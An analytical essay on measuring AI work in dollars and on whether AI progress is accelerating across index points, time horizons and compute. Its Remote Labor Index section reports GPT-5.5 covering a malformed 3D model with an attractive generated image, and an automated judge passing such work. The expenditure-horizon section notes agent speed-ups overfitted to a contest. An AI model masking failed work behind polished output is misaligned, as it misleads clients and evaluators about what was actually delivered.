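Buyers of AI care less about computation than about finished work, which they already measure in money. But a dollar figure for AI work can mean what a person would charge for the same work, what it costs to run the model, or what the user pays. Suppose a model designs a logo for which a freelancer would have charged $200. Running the model costs 5 cents, and the user has a $20 monthly subscription that covers a hundred such jobs, or 20 cents each.

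### What a person would have charged

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) values tasks by what people earn for doing them. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

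A task's value is the estimated time a professional takes to complete it, multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. The average task takes 8.6 hours and is worth $391, though the median value is only $147. No client paid these amounts, and any error in the estimated times carries over into them.

For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with 47.6% of its work rated at least as good as the professional's. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026). These percentages give every task equal weight, whether it is worth $13 or $4,114.

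SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark, uses real freelance programming jobs whose prices total about $1 million. A model's score can be the money it would have earned. But METR found that a job's price was a poor guide to whether a model would succeed, possibly because clients pay extra for urgent or tedious work, which isn't necessarily harder for a machine.

The Remote Labor Index uses whole projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 of them, with a median price of $200 and an average human time of 29 hours. One asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The first results were very low:

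| Agent | Projects completed | Money earned, out of $143,991 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | $210 |

Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 but earned 27% less. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money, so it must have succeeded mostly on cheap ones. I would read very little into the order, because Manus completed six projects and Grok 4 completed five.

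 A single $10,000 project, which is about the top of the price range, would have been worth more than everything these agents earned together.

Completion rates have since risen fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Better test conditions account for some of the rise. Agents originally had one hour per project and little relevant software. In the Fable 5 test they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work.

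People still have to grade the work. An automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, which hid its malformed 3D model.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work. GDPval mostly asks for research and writing, which models are good at. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects whose results evaluators can inspect by looking or listening, so it leans towards video, design and 3D modelling. Programs such as Photoshop also didn't run on the test system, so the agents had to use free substitutes.

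The Remote Labor Index's projects are about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length may matter less than it seems. The Center for AI Safety found that, within the index, models don't succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Models can finish some work in minutes that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but fail to transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

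Neither benchmark covers a whole job. As Brand and Burnham point out, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of files, with no client to question and no company policies to keep in mind. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### What the AI's work costs

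An AI's price per attempt is misleading if most attempts fail. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore calculate the expected cost of one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

At a 25% success rate, a model needs four attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass is four times its cost per attempt. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass. The formula leaves out the cost of finding out which attempts succeeded, and this can change which model is cheaper:

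| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Success rate | 25% | 90% |
| Cost-of-pass | $2.00 | $3.33 |
| Cost-of-pass with a $1 check per attempt | $6.00 | $4.44 |

Erol and colleagues calculate the cost for each problem separately, because models tend to fail consistently on the same problems and an average success rate would hide this. They also include a human expert, who takes over wherever that is cheaper. On a set of contest maths problems, the average cost was $14.01 with GPT-4o and an expert, and $2.03 with o3-mini and an expert. For adding two-digit numbers, a small Llama model was about 400 times cheaper than the reasoning model o1.

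For professional work, checking can cost far more than running the model. In GDPval's public tasks, a professional's work costs $361 on average, and reviewing the AI's version costs $86. GPT-5 itself costs about 76 cents per task, or 1/474 of the professional's price. But if the professional reviews one attempt and redoes the 61% of tasks where GPT-5 falls short, the average cost is:

$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

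So the work becomes only 1.18 times cheaper. The same calculation for four OpenAI models reverses their order:

| Model | Times cheaper, using every output | Times cheaper, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 474 | 1.18 |

GPT-4o is the cheapest model to run, but using it costs more than doing the work by hand. The calculation assumes that a professional redoes every losing task from scratch, which somewhat overstates the cost of using the models, because experts rated many of GPT-5's losing outputs as usable. But it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic.

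A machine may also be able to do a task long before it is worth the cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

### The expenditure horizon

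METR's expenditure horizon is the budget up to which an agent achieves at least as much as people given the same money. Unlike a time horizon, it counts the cost of running the agent and its experiments, and it doesn't reduce the result to success or failure. It suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster.

METR tested the idea in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR asked two leading contestants about six of their improvements, which had taken about 140 hours and added up to a 9.8% gain, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. After also considering a language model's estimates of the effort behind other entries, METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that comes to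 $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500 of human labour per 1% improvement.

Six models then tried to beat a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four, which included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and Opus 4.8 had the longest. Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.3% for $3,300, as people would, but people would have done better with a larger budget.

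The horizon differs from the amount of money an agent saves. Suppose an agent finds a 1% improvement for $500 and then gets stuck. People would need $2,500 to get the same result, so the horizon is $2,500. A company would save $2,000 by stopping the agent at $500, but nothing by letting it spend the full $2,500.

The result also depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is rough:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
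|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumed cost by a factor of 10 changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The speed-ups were small, and some were tuned so closely to this contest that its maintainer would have rejected them. Judging by the maintainer's verdicts, about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's were acceptable.

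An expenditure horizon exists only while people overtake agents at some budget, so there is none once agents do better at every budget. Researchers could still compare what people and agents spend to reach a fixed result, or they could measure agents alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a benchmark that gives agents $10, $50 or $200 for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more to spend.

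### What buyers pay

Revenue has the advantage that buyers spend their own money and can stop if the product is no use to them. It covers every kind of work at once and needs no benchmark. But even adding it up requires choosing an accounting method.

In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. Axios corrected this the next month in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). The higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them. Suppose customers pay a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company passes $60 on to the developer. The developer can report $100 of revenue and $40 of costs, or $60 of revenue. The customers get the same work either way, so comparing two developers' revenue means little unless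 both use the same method.

Revenue can also move in the opposite direction from the work done. If a developer halves its prices and customers buy 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. A model that anyone can download free may do a great deal of work and earn its developer nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay and what they do pay, so none of it appears in revenue.

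### Prices in different places and years

The dollar value of a task depends on who normally does it. GDPval's tasks are worth about $45 per hour of human work, while the Remote Labor Index's projects are worth about $23. One likely reason is that GDPval uses American wages, while the Remote Labor Index uses projects from online freelancers, who compete with people in countries with lower wages. An AI system that can do both kinds of work doesn't become twice as capable by switching to the better-paid kind.

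Prices also fall once machines can do the work. A human computer needed eight minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers by hand, which would cost $4 at $30 an hour. A chip that does a billion such multiplications a second produces $4 billion of value every second at that price, but almost nothing at today's price for arithmetic.

Economists face this difficulty whenever they compare output across years, and call it the index-number problem. Suppose an AI system translates documents and reviews contracts:

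| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents translated | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price per translation | $100 | $1 |
| Contracts reviewed | 10 | 20 |
| Price per review | $500 | $500 |

At each year's own prices, the value of the output falls from $15,000 to $11,000, even though the system does more of both kinds of work. At year 1 prices, it rises by a factor of 7.3, from $15,000 to $110,000. At year 2 prices, it rises by a factor of 2.2, from $5,100 to $11,000. The Fisher index, a common compromise, is the geometric mean of the last two factors, about 4.0, but neither it nor any of the other figures is the single correct measure of growth in capability.

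Mazeika and colleagues base a price index, which they call "autoflation", on a fixed set of projects. It measures how much the set's total price falls when an AI does every project it can complete acceptably for less than the human price. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an AI can do only the $200 one, for $10, the total falls from $1,000 to $810, an autoflation of 19%. Fixing the projects keeps changes in demand out of the index, but the set gradually becomes less typical of what clients buy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, finds that AI-related freelance projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. The average project's price can therefore rise because projects are bigger, even if the same work costs no more than before.

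Money is also a poor measure of work that is harmful or unpaid. If an agent writes fraudulent e-mails for a paying customer, its developer's revenue goes up, and the victims' losses aren't subtracted. Repairing free software that millions of people use may add nothing to that revenue.

### The case for money

Money may still be the least bad way to summarise many kinds of work in one number. A count of finished tasks treats a logo and a legal contract as equal, while prices weight each by what people pay for it. Money can also combine the costs of failed attempts, computing and human checking into one total. A company deciding whether to use an AI system needs that total and usually knows the local wages and this year's prices.

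Money works much less well as a measure of capability. The median GDPval task and the median Remote Labor Index project have similar values, $147 and $200, yet GPT-5's success rate was over 20 times as high on GDPval. Success on $150 tasks in one field is therefore weak evidence of success on $150 tasks in another. Difficulty also doesn't add up the way dollars and hours do, so a system that completes ten $100 jobs may still fail at a $1,000 one.

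A dollar figure is easier to judge if it comes with the number of tasks, the price of each and the cost of checking them. A reader can then recalculate the figure with another country's wages or another year's prices.

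## Whether different units show the same rate of progress

Nobody knows how many dollars of work equal one index point, so we can't directly compare a growth rate in dollars with one in points. But we can measure how much progress has sped up in each unit by dividing the recent rate by the earlier one. If a company's models gain 10 points a year and later 20, the ratio is 2, and we can compare that with the ratio in dollars or hours.

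### How the axis changes the ratio

This ratio stays the same if we move a scale's zero or change the size of its unit. A room that warms by 1°C an hour and then by 2°C an hour warms by 1.8°F and then by 3.6°F, so its warming doubles on both scales. But the ratio can change a lot if we bend the scale, for example by taking logarithms. Here are the rates for three models, GPT-4 (March 2023), o3 (April 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), using index scores from Epoch AI and METR's time horizons:

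| Unit | GPT-4 to o3, per year | o3 to Opus 4.6, per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index points | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.98 |
| Doublings of the time horizon | 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Hours of time horizon | 0.94 | 12.3 | 13 |

(The horizons for GPT-4 and o3 are METR's January 2026 estimates, and the one for Opus 4.6 is from after the March correction.)

Progress is steady when measured in index points, but it speeds up by a factor of 1.3 when measured in doublings and 13 when measured in hours. Switching from hours to minutes would multiply the earlier and later rates by 60, so the ratio between them would still be 13. Switching from hours to doublings lowers the ratio because a logarithm compresses the top of the scale more than the bottom.

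We can also rescale the index in the opposite direction by assuming that capability doubles with every 5 index points, as METR's horizon roughly did when Epoch AI launched the index. If GPT-4 is 1 on this new scale, o3 is 18 and Opus 4.6 is 54, and progress after o3 is more than five times as fast as before. The models and their benchmark scores are the same as in the table. The claims "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI progress is accelerating" are therefore incomplete unless they specify the scale.

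The ratios in the table are rough, too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and this uncertainty alone means the rate from GPT-4 to o3 could be anywhere from 8 to 13 points a year.

A sudden bend in a trend is more robust to a change of units. Suppose a score is passing 50 when its growth jumps from 6 points a year to 14. If we square all the scores, growth jumps from 2 × 50 × 6 = 600 a year to 2 × 50 × 14 = 1,400, which is the same ratio of about 2.3. The ratio is the same because a smooth transformation stretches the scale equally just before and just after the bend. Two units that measure the same thing on differently curved scales should therefore agree on when a sudden bend happened and how sharp it was.

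The index and the time horizon roughly agree on how much progress sped up in 2024. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best index scores have risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio of 2.3. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the growth of horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. That is 3.3 doublings a year compared with 1.6, a ratio of 2.1. But this agreement depends on how one fits the trend, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis, described at the start, found a much bigger speed-up for the index than for horizons.

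### Epoch AI's April 2026 study

Epoch AI tested the case for a speed-up more carefully in April 2026, using four measures:

- its own index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- a new maths index, fitted to individual questions from several benchmarks and maths contests
- an index fitted to results on WeirdML V2, the machine-learning benchmark.

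The study uses the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. Growth counted as accelerating only if the horizon in hours grew faster than exponentially.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Straight line | The rate never changes |
| Two straight lines | Reasoning models and other models each have their own steady rate |
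| Line with an optional bend | The rate changes at most once |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The rate rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The rate rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Progress follows a power of elapsed time greater than 1 |
| Exponential | The rate of gain itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | The score goes to infinity on a particular date |

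A more flexible curve nearly always fits old data better, even when the extra flexibility only fits noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves on data it hadn't used to fit them, a method called cross-validation. For the index, it fitted each curve to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The main measure was the average prediction error over the following six months.

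A burst of releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared four versions of the data. One included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, so that a month with five releases counted no more than a month with one. To see which results were close, Epoch AI dropped single models or stretches of data and checked whether a different curve fit best.

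Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in the index, the horizon and the maths index, however it prepared the data. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models worked best across these three measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. This fit had an advantage, because it was the only one that used information about each model besides its release date. Several accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate or tell whether the pace changed once or keeps increasing. This uncertainty matters for forecasts because the hyperbolic curve and the pair of lines soon give very different predictions.

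On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in their recent training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a bend.

Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and maths. A program can check answers in both fields, which makes them easy targets for reinforcement learning, and AI companies have worked hard on them. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much. It is also unclear from the study which change in 2024 caused the speed-up, because longer reasoning, more computing at run time and heavier reinforcement learning all arrived within a few months of each other.

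### Did the tests change along with the models?

Reasoning models arrived in 2024, but so did many new benchmarks, most of them about maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. The bend in the index may therefore come from the tests. An index built on more and more reasoning questions would favour models that are good at reasoning, and the newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes.

METR's tasks could have produced a similar bend. The suite combines tasks of up to 30 seconds with tasks of about a minute or more. A longer task is often a series of short steps that must all succeed. If an agent's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Long tasks would then show larger differences between agents than short ones, and steady improvement would appear to speed up as agents mastered the short tasks and began to complete the long ones.

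The number of tasks an agent completes does start rising faster at about that point, once it has completed roughly a quarter of the suite. The horizon grows almost exponentially with the share of tasks completed, roughly doubling with each additional 6% of the tasks. Any change in how fast the task count rises therefore also changes how fast the horizon grows. If this account is right, the index and the horizon both start rising faster in 2024 because testers added harder reasoning tasks to both, so their agreement does not independently confirm that progress sped up.

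WeirdML fits this account too. It is a single benchmark with a fairly gentle slope and no later additions, and it shows no bend.

There are several reasons to doubt that the tests explain everything, however. The index's formula already allows for steeper slopes, though imperfectly. The timing for METR's tasks is awkward as well. GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, well past the join between short and long tasks and more than a year before horizons sped up. (The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may be a better suspect. If difficulty hardly rises there, a small improvement would carry an agent through it quickly, and the leading agents went through it in 2024 and early 2025.)

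Models released close together offer the best evidence of a real change, because the tests had little time to change between releases. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base model, came out less than a month later and scores 139.7. At 6 points a year, that 6.6-point gain would have taken over a year.

New benchmarks can't have created this jump between two releases, though an index with more reasoning questions could have made it look larger. Most likely, models did start improving faster at maths and coding in 2024, by an unknown amount. Researchers could get a better estimate by testing old and new models on the same set of tasks, with a wide enough range of difficulty that neither group scores near 0% or 100%.

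### How independent the measures are

The four measures in Epoch AI's study overlap, so together they provide less evidence than four independent measures would. All four use a logistic curve, and if that curve is wrong, it could distort them all in the same direction. They also cover many of the same models. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME are in both the main index and the maths index, and the main index also includes WeirdML, which is itself one of the four measures.

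The indexes also share two fixed points. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on both the main index and the maths index. Both therefore rise by exactly 20 points between June 2024 and August 2025, however much maths ability changed. Only changes of pace within each index can be evidence of a difference between maths progress and overall progress.

High correlations between measures of AI are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because nearly every measure rises over time. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a separate capability scale that correlates at 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, but notes that almost any competent measure would pass this check. The scale also correlates at 0.88 with release dates. Two scales that each correlated that strongly with release date, but had nothing else in common, would still correlate with each other at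 about 0.77. A stricter test would compare models released in the same month.

### Anthropic since October 2025

Some AI companies now track their progress with private indexes that include models they haven't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

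METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR concludes that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

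The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points to another possible reason. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company sped up once. Anthropic's recent bend might therefore be the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning, a year late. This would help explain the 1.4, because the earlier period in METR's comparison already includes OpenAI's faster growth.

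A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. Suppose a company usually gains 14 points a year, and then one year an unusually big model adds an extra 6 points. The company gains 20 points that year, about 1.4 times its usual amount, even if nothing else has changed.

Claude Mythos Preview looks like such a jump. Anthropic placed it 5.8 points above its earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, was only about 1 point above. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Anthropic can't increase model size that much often.

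However, a jump alone doesn't fit all the data. Mowshowitz reports that it could still explain the results for the public models, but not once the unreleased ones are added, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. On that reading, Anthropic sped up, but by less than METR's main figure.

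According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Index scores can't show what caused the speed-up, because a point counts the same whether a person or an AI system had the idea behind it.

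METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to take part of the case on trust. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR relies on donations, so it at least has no fee at stake.

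### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

We can't convert Google DeepMind's points into Anthropic's, but we can compare their ratios of about 1 and 1.9. The two companies may really be improving at different speeds. Or one index may space its hardest tasks further apart than the other, so that the same progress looks steady on one and faster on the other.

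Epoch AI's public index puts both companies on one scale and allows a rough check:

| Company | Models | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2024 to June 2025) | 18 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro (June 2025 to February 2026) | 12 |

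Anthropic's rate rises by a factor of 1.7, and Google DeepMind's falls by about 30%. Choosing different models would change these numbers, and the Google figures stop before Gemini 4. Still, Anthropic's speed-up appears on a scale the company doesn't control, and there is no sign of one at Google DeepMind over this period.

### From index points to hours

The simplest conversion between the units is the number of index points per doubling of the time horizon. A fixed value would make all these comparisons easier, but the value has varied. It was about 5 when Epoch AI launched its index, 4.1 from GPT-4 to o3, and 3.1 from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6.

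Whether a doubling of the horizon takes 5 points or 3.1 matters more as the gap between scores grows. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is 19 points above Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours. At 5 points per doubling, Fable 5.2 would have a horizon of about 170 hours, or one working month. At 3.1 points, its horizon would be over 800 hours, or about five working months. This is one reason to distrust horizons calculated from index scores, like the ones Naam compared with OpenAI's and Google's results on their own research tasks.

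Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons informally from index points to research labour. More capable models do more research work, which leads to better models, which do still more. He thinks a moderate recent rise in the index brought a large increase in quality-adjusted research labour. This reasoning is useful for considering whether progress will speed up further progress, but he doesn't estimate how many workers a point is equivalent to, and any such number would probably change as models improved.

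### From compute to hours

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* links time horizons to the computing power that companies spend on research. It assumes that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that training methods improve because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. Horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the two growth rates have to be proportional:

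future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

OpenAI's horizons and compute have doubled at nearly the same rate, so if its compute began to double every 14 months instead of every 7, its horizons would also double every 14 months.

The model predicts that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a family of models trained by the same methods. The paper checks this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. After each combination of family and benchmark is given its own starting level, a single slope explains about 91% of the remaining variation. Correcting for how far each model's balance of size and training data was from the most efficient one raises this to 95%. This is fairly weak support, because the points still level off somewhat at the top and most of the horizons are estimates from other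 benchmarks.

The paper then applies the formula to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The first model with a 50% horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80% horizon of one month would be delayed by seven years.

These forecasts assume that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out a large speed-up from AI doing the research. However, METR's assessment of Anthropic attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI and none to faster growth in training compute. If METR is right, horizons could keep growing quickly after compute growth slows, and the old ratio would give dates that are too late.

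### Whether cheap models catch up

The gap between two developers can grow when measured in one unit and shrink when measured in another. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that models made on a small budget will become more comparable to the best ones, because extra compute reduces loss by less and less. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to other measures and finds that the gap keeps growing on some.

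Both developers in their model benefit from better chips and better methods, but only the frontier developer also spends more on training every year. Suppose the cheap developer's effective compute grows fourfold a year and the frontier developer's grows sixteenfold. Both start with a loss of 1 above the irreducible minimum, and that excess falls as effective compute to the power 0.1:

| Year | Cheap model's excess loss | Frontier model's excess loss | Difference | Ratio |
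|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 4 |
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 16 |

The difference between the two losses shrinks after year 5 because both are approaching the minimum, but the ratio of their excess losses (the amounts above that minimum) doubles every five years. A plot of the losses on a linear axis therefore shows the model with the higher loss catching up, while a plot of the excess losses on a logarithmic axis shows it falling further behind.

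Time horizons have no upper limit, so they can diverge too. If horizons grew as the square root of effective compute, the cheap model's would double every year and the frontier model's would quadruple. If both started at one hour, after five years the cheap model's horizon would be 32 hours and the frontier model's would be 1,024 hours.

Fogelson and colleagues use "utility function" to mean how much a given gain in capability matters for a real-world aim, which can differ between users. Someone who wants e-mails summarised may soon be unable to tell the two models apart. But a bank defending itself against attackers who use the frontier model would have good reason to care about the growing gap in horizons.
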